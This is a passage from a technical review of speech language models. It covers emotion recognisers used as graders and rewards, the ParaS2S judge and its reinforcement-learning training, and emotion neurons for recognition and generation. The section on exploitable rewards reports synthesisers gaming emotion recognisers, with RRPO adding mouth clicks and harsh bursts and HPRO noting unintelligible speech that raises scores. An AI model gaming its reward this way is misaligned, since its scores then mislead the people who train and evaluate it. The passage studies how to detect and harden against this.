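A more direct way to look for transfer is to train one model on both tasks. *UniStyle* (2024) is an early example. Its developers observed that describing and synthesising speaking styles are usually studied separately, and they built a single framework for both. Because speech with style descriptions is scarce, they trained it in two stages and also used unlabelled data. They report the best results at the time for describing styles, and expressive speech in voices absent from the training data. *ParaMETA*, by Lou, Paik and colleagues, also aims to learn one set of style representations for recognition and generation.

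A model that both describes and synthesizes speaking styles well shows that the two tasks are compatible, but it might have done each task just as well if trained on that task alone. Testing this would require training the same model three times, once on description, once on synthesis and once on both, with the same number of examples of a task in every run that includes it. If the model trained on both described styles better than the one trained only on description, training on synthesis would have improved its understanding of style.

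SpeechCombine's training data would suit this experiment well. Du and colleagues could keep the captions that come before the speech and drop those that come after it, which would train the model to produce described styles but not to describe them. They could then test how well it detects emphasis. They could also run the reverse experiment, training the model only to describe styles and testing how well it produces them. If training one skill did not improve the other, different speech formats could not be the reason, because SpeechCombine uses the same prosody tokens for input and output speech. The result would suggest that the language model itself learns the two skills separately.

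## Using emotion recognisers to grade and train speech

Human listeners can judge whether a model told to sound sad did so, but they are slow and expensive, so researchers often use an emotion recogniser instead. SpeechCombine's emotion scores came from emotion2vec, and FlexiVoice got part of its training reward from an emotion recogniser. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses emotional consistency as one of several rewards for a dialogue model. In all of these projects, one model's measured or learned style control depends on another model's style understanding.

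Suppose that a share $t$ of a model's replies really have the requested style. The recogniser accepts a share $s$ of those replies and wrongly accepts a share $f$ of the others. The measured success rate is then

$$m = s\,t + f\,(1 - t)$$

Comparing two models with an emotion recogniser is fair only if its error rates are the same for both. If a model succeeds 80% of the time and the recogniser accepts 60% of its good replies and 10% of its bad ones, the model scores 50%. A second model succeeds only 60% of the time, but its voice suits the recogniser, which accepts 90% of its good replies and 10% of its bad ones. The second model scores 58% and appears to be better.

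Errors matter more when the recogniser also trains the model. If the model says "I got the job" in a convincingly sad voice and the recogniser labels it neutral, the model gets no reward. Training then pushes it towards whatever the recogniser does label as sad.

### Emotion recognition on synthetic speech

In a paper published at the ACL conference in July 2026, Ge and colleagues tested whether recognisers trained on human speech, mainly emotion2vec, also work on synthetic speech. Two of their synthesisers, CosyVoice 2 and IndexTTS 2, read text aloud, and the other two, Kimi-Audio and GLM-4-Voice, are conversational models. The conversational models' first replies weren't emotional enough, so the researchers asked them to repeat the answer with a clearer emotion and used the second or third attempt.

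For the main comparison, the researchers transcribed human recordings from three datasets (IEMOCAP, RAVDESS and TESS) and synthesised the same sentences with emotion. Four annotators removed clips in which the intended emotion was unclear. The researchers then trained one copy of emotion2vec on the human recordings and another on the synthetic ones. The table gives the accuracy of both copies and of two recognisers used without retraining, C2SER (an open model) and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

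| Recogniser | Human IEMOCAP (%) | Human RAVDESS (%) | Human TESS (%) | Synthetic IEMOCAP (%) | Synthetic TESS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| emotion2vec, trained on human speech | 71.3 | 77.9 | 99.6 | 49.6 | 15.3 |
| emotion2vec, trained on synthetic speech | 55.7 | 22.1 | 15.0 | 89.2 | 91.8 |
| C2SER | 78.6 | 53.9 | 47.5 | 74.2 | 54.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.1 | 30.8 | 22.1 | 72.0 | 26.5 |

Random guessing would score 25% on IEMOCAP, which has four emotions here, and 14% on the other datasets, which have seven. On TESS, emotion2vec's accuracy falls from near-perfect to chance when it is trained on human speech and tested on synthetic speech, or the reverse. The version trained on synthetic speech recognised every neutral human clip in TESS but at most 2.5% of the clips for any other emotion, so it probably labelled almost every clip neutral.

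TESS may exaggerate the problem. It has only two speakers, and a recogniser trained on their recordings can learn how those two people sound when angry or sad. Some of the drop might occur with any unfamiliar voice, human or synthetic. A useful control would be human recordings from a dataset the recogniser had not trained on.

Ge and colleagues' results for C2SER and Gemini 2.5 Pro don't support their conclusion that even the best recognisers do significantly worse on synthetic speech than on human speech. On synthetic speech, C2SER scores four percentage points lower on IEMOCAP but seven higher on TESS, and Gemini scores higher on both. Gemini's main weakness on TESS is that it recognises few emotions in either kind of speech. Annotators had removed unclear synthetic clips, which makes the synthetic sets easier and could hide a real drop in performance. Still, the strong evidence of failure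 on synthetic voices is for emotion2vec, and there is only weak evidence that recognisers in general share the problem.

### Why emotion2vec fails

Ge and colleagues considered several explanations for emotion2vec's poor results on synthetic speech, but none accounted for all of them. The synthesisers might have failed to express the emotions, but emotion2vec still did badly after the annotators had removed the unclear clips. Having too few examples of disgust, fear and surprise in its training data could explain some of the results for CosyVoice 2, but with the other synthesisers, accuracy also fell for happiness, anger and sadness, which are common in that data. The 3,028 test sentences, which GPT-4o had written, might have been too unlike those in the training data, but emotion2vec also failed on synthetic versions of the TESS sentences.

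That left the synthesis process. CosyVoice 2 works in three steps. A language model turns the text into speech tokens, a second component turns the tokens into a spectrogram (a map of the energy at each frequency over time), and a vocoder turns the spectrogram into a waveform. The researchers started the process at different points, using the spectrogram or the tokens of a real TESS recording in place of generated ones:

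| What emotion2vec received | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original human recording | 83.9 |
| Recording rebuilt from its own spectrogram | 82.4 |
| Recording rebuilt from its own speech tokens | 84.1 |
| Speech generated from the text | 34.6 |
| Speech generated from the text, clear clips only | about 50 |

In the last three rows, the synthesiser also had the original recording as a guide to the voice. Accuracy falls only when the language model chooses the tokens, and IndexTTS 2 showed the same pattern. The tokens can therefore carry emotion that emotion2vec recognises, but a language model produces different token sequences from those that come from human speech.

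Removing the unclear clips recovers about 15 of the 50 points lost, so the synthesiser's failure to express the emotion accounts for nearly a third of the loss. The annotation method may explain part of the rest. The annotators knew the intended emotion and only had to say whether the clip clearly expressed it, while emotion2vec had to choose from a list. Someone told that a voice is fearful may accept a clip they would otherwise have called surprised. When Corrêa and colleagues asked people to name the emotion in CosyVoice2's speech themselves, people were right about 58% of the time. A fair comparison would give the annotators the same choices as the recogniser.

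Emotion2vec's internal representation also reflects the source of the audio more clearly than the emotion. Simple classifiers using it distinguished human from synthetic speech with 99.8% accuracy and identified the vocoder with 96% accuracy, but identified the emotion with only 60%. These percentages aren't directly comparable because the tasks have different numbers of categories, but a recogniser built on this representation could easily mistake a synthesiser's artefacts for signs of emotion.

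Training on both kinds of speech helped only with material similar to the training data. A classifier built on emotion2vec scored 88.7% on synthetic speech of that sort. On synthetic versions of sentences from another dataset, CREMA-D, it scored 32.8% with the two synthesisers used in training and 49.4% with four new ones. The researchers then penalised the classifier for using information that reveals the source of the audio. They report that this did not improve generalisation, but it raised the 32.8% score to between 41% and 51%, depending on the version. There was no similar gain with the new synthesisers. Fine-tuning a speech language model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, on the same data worked better. It scored 68.9% with the familiar synthesisers and 57.1% with the new ones, compared with 82.2% on CREMA-D's human recordings.

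These errors can distort comparisons between speaking models. Ge and colleagues had GPT-4o mini TTS and GPT-4o Audio speak the CREMA-D sentences and kept only the clips that annotators judged to have a clear emotion. Emotion2vec's label matched the intended emotion in 33% of the GPT-4o mini TTS clips and 53% of the GPT-4o Audio clips. Across synthesis systems, they found no strong positive relationship between emotion2vec's accuracy and the share of clips that annotators considered expressive.

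### Agreement with listeners

Lin and colleagues also relied on emotion2vec to detect style amnesia, so they compared it with human listeners. They sampled 720 clips from all six systems, all four turns, and six styles (four emotions and two accents). Three paid listeners judged whether each clip had the required style, and the majority decided. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

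$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of clips on which the two judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Emotion2vec agreed with listeners on emotion with a kappa of 0.476, and Voxlect, an accent classifier, agreed with them on accent with a kappa of 0.809. If the listeners and the automatic judge each accepted half of the clips, they would agree on half by chance, and these kappas would mean that they disagreed on about 26% of clips for emotion and 10% for accent. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with listeners less, with kappas of 0.464 for emotion and 0.741 for accent.

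Emotion is harder partly because people disagree about it. Lin and colleagues point out that annotators agreed with each other at only 0.27 on IEMOCAP and 0.43 on MELD, two widely used emotion datasets, as measured by a related form of kappa. In CREMA-D, annotators who heard a clip a second time gave it the same label only about 70% of the time. Emotion2vec's 0.476 looks respectable beside these figures, though the comparison slightly favours it because its score measures agreement on a yes-or-no question with a majority vote, which is more stable than one person's opinion.

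A program can calculate volume and pace from the recording, so grading them doesn't require a trained recogniser. An emotion recogniser has to learn from examples that people have labelled, so it can fail on voices unlike those examples.

The recogniser's errors are unlikely to have created the decline that Lin and colleagues observed. If its error rates for a given model stay the same from turn to turn, the measured drop equals the true drop multiplied by $s - f$, so an imperfect recogniser would make the decline look smaller than it was. The ranking of models by emotion is less reliable, because emotion2vec may be more accurate on some voices than on others.

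General audio models aren't reliable graders either. *EmoVoice* (2025) describes a test in which 25 people rated 360 clips from six speech systems. The automatic measures, which included GPT-4o and Gemini as judges, all had rank correlations below 0.5 with the human ratings of individual clips. That is too low for a training reward, which has to reliably identify the better of two clips.

### Rewards that a speaker can exploit

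*RRPO* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) shows how training a synthesiser directly on a recogniser's output can go wrong. The training method calculates which small changes to the speech tokens would make the recogniser more confident in the intended emotion, then adjusts the synthesiser to make those changes. Trained this way, CosyVoice 2 learned to add mouth clicks and harsh bursts to its consonants, which raised the recogniser's score although they did not sound like emotion.

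The researchers then made the recogniser harder to fool. They trained it to be less certain of its labels, mixed pieces of different recordings together, and disturbed its internal representation in the ways most likely to cause an error. Twenty listeners rated speech from each version from 1 to 5:

| Training of CosyVoice 2 | Emotion | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.27 | 3.65 |
| Imitating emotional recordings | 3.52 | 3.72 |
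| Reward from the ordinary recogniser | 3.65 | 3.61 |
| Reward from the hardened recogniser | 3.78 | 3.81 |

Even the ordinary reward made the speech sound more emotional to listeners, so the model had not only learned to exploit the recogniser. The drop in naturalness could be chance, since the 95% margin of error on the 3.61 is 0.13. The clicks are better evidence of exploitation than the ratings. The hardened recogniser was also more accurate on recordings from outside its training data. Its accuracy rose from 64.4% to 81.7% on one Chinese dataset, but only from 66.0% to 68.0% on IEMOCAP.

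*HPRO* (2026) warns that models can also exploit an emotion recogniser by making their speech unintelligible, which can raise their emotion scores. It proposes separate tokens for words and style, so that a speech recogniser can check the words while an emotion recogniser rewards the style.

### ParaS2S and its judge

*ParaS2S* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a judge built specifically for spoken conversation and uses it to train Kimi-Audio. Its benchmark tests style adaptation, and most of its queries come in pairs with the same words in contrasting voices. For example, one user says happily that the city is planning a mall near her house, and another says it angrily. Suitable replies share the first user's excitement and ask the second what worries her.

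A text model wrote the queries and rejected any whose words revealed the speaker's state or whose best reply did not depend on the voice. Speech synthesisers turned the rest into audio, and three annotators checked the results. This gave 2,400 synthetic recordings, divided equally between emotion, sarcasm, age and gender. Another 1,490 recordings come from human conversations in IEMOCAP and MELD. Only emotion and sarcasm are styles, since age and gender are traits of the speaker.

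The judge uses several models to process the audio. Whisper transcribes the user and the reply, separate classifiers identify the user's emotion, sarcasm, age and gender, and an audio model, AudioReasoner, describes the tone of the reply. A text model, GPT-4.1, then takes all of these outputs and rates the reply from 1 to 5 according to written guidelines.

The emotion and sarcasm classifiers are versions of emotion2vec with extra training, which Yang and colleagues call PolyTone. This training uses the same sentence in several styles, as FlexiVoice's first training stage does, so the classifiers can't rely on the words.

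To check the judge, three experts rated replies from speech models and synthesisers. The table shows how well scores from different versions of the judge correlated with the experts' ratings, averaged over the four categories. Every version except the last also received both transcripts.

| Information about the voices | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|
| User's true traits and style | 0.757 |
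| User's true traits and style, description of the reply's tone | 0.776 |
| User's true traits and style, emotion label for the reply | 0.731 |
| Classifiers' guesses with PolyTone, description of the reply's tone | 0.723 |
| Classifiers' guesses without PolyTone, description of the reply's tone | 0.701 |
| Both recordings, judged directly by GPT Audio | 0.618 |

The fourth row is the fairest comparison with GPT Audio, because the judge in that row also has to work out the user's style from the recording. That judge still does clearly better than GPT Audio. PolyTone accounts for a small part of the difference and helps most with emotion and sarcasm.

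A weakness of the judge is that most of its agreement with the experts comes from assessing whether the words suit the user. The version in the first row has no information about how the reply sounded, yet it correlates with the experts almost as well as the best version. Adding an emotion label for the reply made the judge worse, perhaps because labels such as "happy" or "sad" don't describe a tone such as "reassuring".

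The judge is somewhat sensitive to the voice, but much less so than the experts. When four synthesisers spoke the same suitable replies, it ranked them in the same order as the experts did, but its average scores for the best and worst differed by only 0.19 points, compared with 0.50 for the experts.

### Training with the judge

The full judge is too slow to score every reply during training, so Yang and colleagues trained a faster model to imitate it. Their procedure has five steps:

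1. Kimi-Audio learns from examples of suitable spoken replies. Without this warm-up, it answers both versions of a query in much the same way, so there are few good replies to reward.
2. The warmed-up model gives 32 replies to each of up to 10,000 spoken queries, and the full judge scores them all.
3. Qwen2.5-Omni learns to predict those scores from the recordings of the query and the reply. It becomes the reward model.
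4. Kimi-Audio gives eight replies to each new query, and the reward model scores them.
5. Training makes the replies with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The process then returns to step 4.

The fifth step uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each reply only with the others in its group. If reply $g$ has score $r_g$, and the group has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the reply's advantage is

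$$\hat{A}_g = \frac{r_g - \mu}{\sigma}$$

In a group of four with scores of 5, 3, 3 and 1, the advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. If all replies get the same score, the model learns nothing from that query. This happened often in experiments with groups of two.

The reward model needs no labels for the new queries, so reinforcement learning can use recorded speech alone. A model warmed up on 20 hours of examples and then trained with reinforcement learning beat one trained only on 100 hours of examples. With only five hours of warm-up examples, reinforcement learning did not improve the model, because it produced too few good replies.

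### Results against cascades and human ratings

Yang and colleagues compared the models with two cascades. One received only a transcript of the user's speech. The other also received the correct label for the user's style or trait, which no real system would have. Ten people who didn't know the scoring guidelines also rated a sample of the replies.

| System | Judge (1–5) | People (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
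| Cascade, transcript only | 3.18 | 3.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 3.37 | 3.54 |
| Kimi-Audio | 2.35 | 2.70 |
| Kimi-Audio, supervised fine-tuning | 3.96 | 4.00 |
| Kimi-Audio, reinforcement learning | 4.38 | 4.30 |
| Cascade, correct label supplied | 4.73 | 4.92 |

A model that ignores the user's voice should score about 3, because a reply that suits one version of a query perfectly will often be wrong for the other. The transcript-only cascade and most existing speech models score close to that. The judge gave the best of these speech models, Gemini, 3.55.

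Reinforcement learning improved on supervised fine-tuning by about 10% in the judge's scores and just under 8% in human raters' scores. (The published average is 4.38, but its six category scores average 4.35. The gain is about 10% either way.) On synthetic queries, the human raters' scores rose most for gender, by 0.57 points, and rose by 0.29 points for both emotion and sarcasm, so style did improve, but by less than the headline figure suggests.

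The cascade given the correct label beat the trained model by a wide margin. Yang and colleagues already had classifiers that could estimate that label from the recording, but they did not test a cascade that used those estimates. If such a cascade scored above 4.4, using the recognisers directly would work better than using them to train a speech language model.

StyleBench showed that Kimi-Audio could already change the emotion in its voice on request. However, it seldom gave replies that suited the user's voice. Training probably taught it to connect what it heard to what it said. Yang and colleagues didn't test whether it also became better at naming emotions or following style instructions, so the gain can't be attributed to either.

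### Whether a purpose-built judge is enough

ParaS2S avoids some of the problems that Ge and colleagues found, mainly because its training judge uses emotion2vec only on the user's speech. That speech is synthetic and comes from the same kinds of synthesisers as the classifier's training data. A retrained emotion2vec did well under these conditions in Ge and colleagues' experiments. It is less certain that the classifier would work with other voices. The benchmark doesn't test this, because its judge receives the correct label for the user.

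ParaS2S also leaves unsolved the problem of judging how a reply sounds. Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt to solve it in *Toward Human-Aligned Judgement of Speech Emotion Similarity*. They had five people compare pairs of synthetic clips and say which was emotionally closer to a human recording, and by how much. They then trained a judge, SES-Judge, on 2,974 of these comparisons. They tested it on recordings from another dataset, with one clip in every pair coming from a synthesis system absent from its training data. SES-Judge chose the same clip as most listeners 75.0% of the time, compared with 65.5% for comparing emotion2vec's representations of the clips, 60.6% for asking Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 50% for guessing.

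The human comparisons mattered more than exposure to synthetic speech. Tsai and colleagues also trained ordinary emotion classifiers on the same synthetic clips, labelling each clip with the emotion of the recording it was supposed to imitate. The best of these reached 66.6%, compared with 70.6% for the same classifier trained without the synthetic clips. This is probably because many clips don't express the intended emotion, so their labels are wrong. Labels based on what people hear avoid this problem. *SDiaReward* (2026) takes a similar approach to whole conversations, using 11,000 pairs of preferred and rejected dialogues, and also reports that its judge beats general audio models.

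SES-Judge still disagrees with listeners on a quarter of the pairs, and its creators have not yet used it as a reward. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) found in *WavAlign* that automatic judges agreed with people less about how replies sounded than about their content. They therefore applied the reward only to the text tokens and trained the speech tokens on examples.

With Kimi-Audio, this method scored 2.90 on VStyle, compared with 2.65 when the reward applied to every token and 2.71 for learning from examples alone. Yang and colleagues rewarded the speech tokens too and still made large gains, but their judge responds mostly to words, so those gains may have come mainly from the text. Chen, Ji and colleagues say a better judge of audio could change their conclusion.

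The clearest sign that a model has learned to exploit its judge would be that the judge's scores keep rising while listeners' ratings stall or fall. The ParaS2S results allow a rough check. Supervised fine-tuning, which did not use the judge's scores, raised listeners' ratings by 81% as much as it raised the judge's scores. Reinforcement learning, which did use them, raised listeners' ratings by 78% as much, based on the category averages. That second figure should have been much lower if the model had mainly learned to exploit the judge. However, the human sample was small, and two points in training can't show whether the judge's scores and listeners' ratings would have diverged later.

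Listeners could rate replies from several stages of training to see whether that happens. Researchers could also have a synthesiser read the trained model's replies in a flat voice and score them again. If the judge's score hardly changed but listeners' ratings dropped, the judge would have been rewarding the words, and the training would provide little evidence about style control.

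## Emotion neurons for recognition and for generation

Benchmarks and training studies compare what models can do, but style control and style understanding could also use different internal components. Two studies with overlapping authors searched for such components in Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Schuller and Sisman, 2026) looked for neurons that help the models recognise an emotion. Two months later, *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same method to look for neurons that help the models produce one.

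### What counts as a neuron

Both studies focus on the language model inside each system, which has 28 layers in Qwen2.5-Omni and in Kimi-Audio. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward block turns a token's internal state into two long lists of numbers, $u$ and $v$. A function called SiLU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, turns $u$ into a list of gates, $g$. The block then multiplies each gate by the matching number in $v$ and combines the products:

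$$g = \mathrm{SiLU}(u), \qquad h = W(g \odot v)$$

A neuron in these studies is one entry in $g$. A gate value near zero blocks the matching entry in $v$, and a large one lets it through. The researchers count a neuron as active on a token when its gate value is above zero.

### Selecting emotion neurons

The researchers first collect examples in which the model succeeds, so that its errors don't blur the pattern. They then calculate $P_n(e)$, the share of tokens on which neuron $n$ is active in examples of emotion $e$. Of the selection rules they compare, the contrastive one generally gives the most emotion-specific results. It scores a neuron by how far its most frequent emotion leads the runner-up:

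$$s_n(e) = \begin{cases} P_n(e) - \max\limits_{e' \neq e} P_n(e') & \text{if } P_n \text{ is highest for } e \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a neuron is active on 40% of tokens in angry examples, 25% in happy ones, 22% in sad ones and 20% in neutral ones. Its score is 0.15 for anger and 0 for the other emotions. Another neuron is active on 95% of tokens in angry examples and 94% in each of the others, so its score for anger is only 0.01. For each emotion, the researchers keep the 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores.

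Choosing the most active neurons instead would favour those that are active for almost any input, which tend to have general functions. When Zhao, Schuller and Sisman chose neurons this way in a third model, Audio Flamingo 3, and switched off those selected for one emotion, recognition of that emotion fell by 34.6 percentage points and recognition of the others fell by 35.3.

### Testing for cause

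A neuron can be active during angry speech without affecting what the model does. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) reports that replacing some of the emotion information a classifier could read inside a model had little effect on the model's answer.

Both neuron studies therefore change the selected neurons while the model is running. They switch neurons off by setting the gates to zero, and amplify them by multiplying the gates by $1 + \alpha$, so with $\alpha = 1$ a gate of 0.8 becomes 1.6. If the neurons matter specifically for anger, switching them off should make the model worse on anger but not on the other emotions. Switching off the same number of random neurons should have little effect.

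### Switching off recognition

Zhao, Schuller and Sisman played the models recordings from IEMOCAP, MELD and MSP-Podcast and had them choose the speaker's emotion from five numbered options. They shuffled the options for every clip so that a neuron that only favoured the answer "3" would not be mistaken for an anger neuron. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Switched off: same emotion / others | Random neurons switched off | Amplified: same emotion / others |
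|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | −13.50 / +1.75 | +0.32 | +2.73 / −0.60 |
| Kimi-Audio | −11.65 / +0.44 | −0.51 | +1.94 / −0.39 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | −14.63 / +0.70 | −0.13 | +3.35 / −0.72 |

On these tests, switching off an emotion's neurons reduces Qwen2.5-Omni's recognition of that emotion from an average of about 46% to about 33%. Guessing would give 20%, so the model can still recognise the emotion to some extent without those neurons.

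The neurons may affect how likely the model is to answer with a particular emotion more than its ability to recognise that emotion. If switching off the anger neurons made the model less likely to answer "angry", it would miss more angry clips but mislabel fewer of the others as angry. That would produce the pattern in the table, a large loss for one emotion and a small gain for the rest. Reporting how often the model wrongly answers "angry", before and after, would help distinguish the two explanations.

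Another experiment fits this account. The researchers amplified the neurons for every emotion at once, which doesn't favour any one answer. At the highest strength, average accuracy rose by 0.3 points in Qwen2.5-Omni and 1.0 in Audio Flamingo 3, but fell by 3.2 in Kimi-Audio. If amplification made the models better at recognising emotion, the gains should have been larger. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman suggest instead that the neurons for different emotions interfere with each other.

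It is also unclear how much these neurons depend on the voice. The recordings come from conversations and podcasts, where people who sound angry often say angry things, and both Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3 rely heavily on words in other tests. Some of the "anger neurons" may therefore respond to angry language. Neurons selected from one collection usually had some effect on the same emotion in another, but they could still be responding to language, because angry words occur in all three collections.

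### Amplifying generation

Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues gave each model a recording of a sentence read in a neutral voice and asked it to repeat the sentence in an angry, happy, sad or surprised voice. The recordings come from the Emotional Speech Database (ESD), in which ten English speakers read the same 350 sentences in each of five emotions. The researchers selected neurons only from attempts in which a recogniser detected the requested emotion and the word error rate was at most 15%. They then amplified these neurons with $\alpha = 1$ and had two judge models, emotion2vec and Qwen3-Omni, label the emotion in the generated speech.

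In the table, each pair of figures gives emotion2vec's verdict, then Qwen3-Omni's. "Match" is the percentage of clips labelled with the requested emotion.

| Model | Match before | Change, same emotion's neurons | Change, other emotions' neurons | Word error rate before / after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 25.10 / 11.93 | +4.27 / +3.60 | +0.34 / −0.05 | 19.00 / 29.65 |
| Kimi-Audio | 25.06 / 15.62 | +1.19 / +7.65 | −0.19 / +0.96 | 2.82 / 4.74 |
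| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 2.07 / 7.88 | −0.20 / +0.40 | −0.08 / +0.09 | 2.95 / 2.95 |

(Kimi-Audio's 25.06 is the mean of its four published scores, since the paper misprints its average.)

Amplifying the sadness neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni helps the model sound sad, while amplifying another emotion's neurons doesn't. The two judges, emotion2vec and Qwen3-Omni, give similar estimates of the effect's size. Amplifying random neurons raises the match with the target emotion by only 0.52 points according to emotion2vec and 0.01 according to Qwen3-Omni. Switching off an emotion's neurons makes Qwen2.5-Omni worse at producing that emotion. The evidence for the other models is weaker. The judges give different estimates of how much Kimi-Audio improves, and the interventions have little effect on MiniCPM-o 4.5.

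Twenty people compared 100 pairs of Qwen2.5-Omni clips, each with one normal and one amplified clip, and chose the one that better expressed the target emotion. They preferred the amplified clip in 62% of pairs and the normal one in 27%, and were undecided about the rest. The preference was strongest for happiness (69%) and weakest for anger (54%). The gain of about four points in emotion match therefore understates the difference people can hear, probably because a voice can become sadder without becoming sad enough for a recogniser to label it sad.

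The effect also depends on the speaker. With voices that the researchers had not used to select the neurons, the gain stayed strong for anger, shrank for surprise and sadness, and disappeared for happiness.

### Changing the words

Qwen2.5-Omni's word error rate rose from 19.00% to 29.65%, which means that the model departed further from the sentence it was supposed to repeat. The researchers calculated the rate from the text that the model writes alongside its speech, so the rise does not mean that the speech became harder to understand. An automatic measure of naturalness hardly changed.

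So the neurons may make the model's language more emotional as well as its voice. With $\alpha = 2$, the match rose by 8.89 points when measured with emotion2vec and by 20.67 with Qwen3-Omni, but the word error rate reached 204%, which means the model was adding many words. Qwen3-Omni is a language model and may have detected emotion in those words, which would explain the much larger gain. Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues don't report whether the added words were emotional.

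Amplifying less reduces this problem. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the word error rate was 20.67%, and the match rose by 2.00 and 1.13 points. To isolate the voice, researchers could force the model to write the original sentence and amplify the neurons only while it speaks.

Some of the neurons may also have been selected from few examples. Before amplification, emotion2vec detected anger in 0.13% of Qwen2.5-Omni's attempts to sound angry. If the researchers also used emotion2vec to filter the recordings, that rate would leave about two usable examples from the 1,200 set aside for selection. They found that selections from only ten examples were unstable.

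### The speech synthesis module

Qwen2.5-Omni's language model passes its output to a separate module that produces the speech. Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues selected and amplified neurons in that module in the same way, with almost no effect. The emotion match rose by 0.12 points when scored with emotion2vec and fell by 0.42 points when scored with Qwen3-Omni, and the word error rate rose by 0.19 points.

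This suggests that the choice of emotion can be influenced more easily in the language model than in the synthesis module. The synthesis module may still play a part, since the experiment changed only its feed-forward neurons and used only one strength. Recognition and generation could also share emotion neurons, since the language model is the only part that both use.

### The missing comparison

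Neither paper measures the overlap between recognition neurons and generation neurons. The recognition study leaves to future work whether its neurons also matter for expressive speech, and the generation study does not test this. The comparison would be simple because both studies select neurons from the same layers of Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio and cover anger, happiness, sadness and surprise.

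A natural measure is the Jaccard overlap, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Deciding what counts as a low overlap is difficult. Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues selected generation neurons twice using the same task and selection rule, once from attempts that a recogniser had accepted and once from attempts that people had accepted. The average overlap between the two selections was only 0.118, ranging from 0.071 for surprise to 0.217 for anger. If each selection contained 1,000 neurons, an overlap of 0.118 would mean that they shared about 211.

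Two selections of neurons for a single task can overlap by 12%, so the same overlap between recognition and generation neurons would not be evidence that they are separate. Two random selections of 0.5% of the neurons would overlap by about 0.25%. Researchers should compare the overlap between recognition and generation neurons with both figures, and check whether the neurons for recognizing anger overlap more with those for producing anger than with those for producing sadness.

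The overlap between recognition neurons selected in different languages gives a similar baseline. In *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Koehn and colleagues (2026) selected these neurons separately in eight languages, using four models, including Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio. The overlap was below 0.10 for most pairs of languages.

Sets of neurons with little overlap can still have similar effects. Zhao, Koehn and colleagues switched off the neurons in Kimi-Audio that they had selected using English, then tested the model in French, German, Persian and Russian. Recognition of the target emotion fell by 12.8 points relative to recognition of the other emotions, almost as much as the 13.0 points in the eight languages used for selection. In the generation study, the neurons selected with human judgements raised Qwen2.5-Omni's emotion match by 3.15 and 2.92 points,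 nearly as much as those selected with a recogniser, and with a smaller rise in word errors. A model probably has many neurons with similar roles, and small differences in the examples determine which of them make the top 0.5%.

### Comparing layers

In the recognition study, emotion neurons cluster in layer 0, layers 6–8 and layers 19–22, with few in layers 15–18. In the generation study, they are concentrated in layers 11–15 in Qwen2.5-Omni and layers 19–22 in Kimi-Audio. These locations might seem to suggest that recognition and generation use separate mechanisms in Qwen2.5-Omni and a shared one in Kimi-Audio.

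However, the locations are not stable enough to support either conclusion. In *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) again selected recognition neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni, using the same contrastive rule and recordings from MSP-Podcast. This time, most neurons were in a band of middle layers and few were in the early layers. The emotion set and question format differed slightly, which may have been enough to change the locations.

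Similar locations wouldn't show that the recognition and generation neurons are the same either. The generation neurons selected by people and those selected by a recogniser were distributed almost identically across the layers, but most of the individual neurons differed.

### Using one task's neurons in the other

Selecting neurons in one task and switching them off in another is a better test than counting shared neurons. Zhao, Sun and colleagues did this with emotion recognition from voices and from photographs of faces. In Qwen2.5-Omni, switching off the neurons selected from faces lowered recognition of the same emotion in faces by 10.40 points. Switching off those selected from voices lowered it by 7.20 points, while recognition of the other emotions fell by only 0.73 points on average. Switching off the neurons selected from faces also lowered recognition of the same emotion in voices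 by 7.33 points, compared with 11.73 for those selected from voices.

Recognising emotion in faces and in voices therefore seems to depend partly on the same neurons. But both tasks end with the model choosing an emotion from a list, so the shared neurons could represent the concept of anger, or they could help the model choose it as the answer. Recognising anger and sounding angry have different outputs, so they might share fewer neurons.

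To test whether style understanding and style control share a mechanism, researchers could switch off the neurons for recognizing anger while the model is prompted to speak angrily, and the neurons for generating anger while it identifies angry voices. If both experiments caused a loss specific to anger, the two capabilities would share at least part of a mechanism. If each set of neurons affected only its own task, that would be good evidence for separate mechanisms. Only one experiment might cause a loss, for example if generation relied on the recognition neurons but not the reverse.

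Such an experiment would need to control for the words in the prompt and in the speech. In the generation task, the request names the target emotion, so a neuron that responds to the word "angry" could qualify as a generation neuron. In the recognition task, the question lists all the emotions every time, but the speaker's own words may reveal the right one. A shared neuron might therefore represent the concept of anger in text and have little to do with how a voice sounds.

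Selecting the recognition neurons using ESD as well would remove part of this problem. Researchers could also select a third set of neurons while the model reads or writes text about anger, then remove that set and check whether the recognition and generation neurons still overlap.

### An emotion circuit in a speech synthesiser

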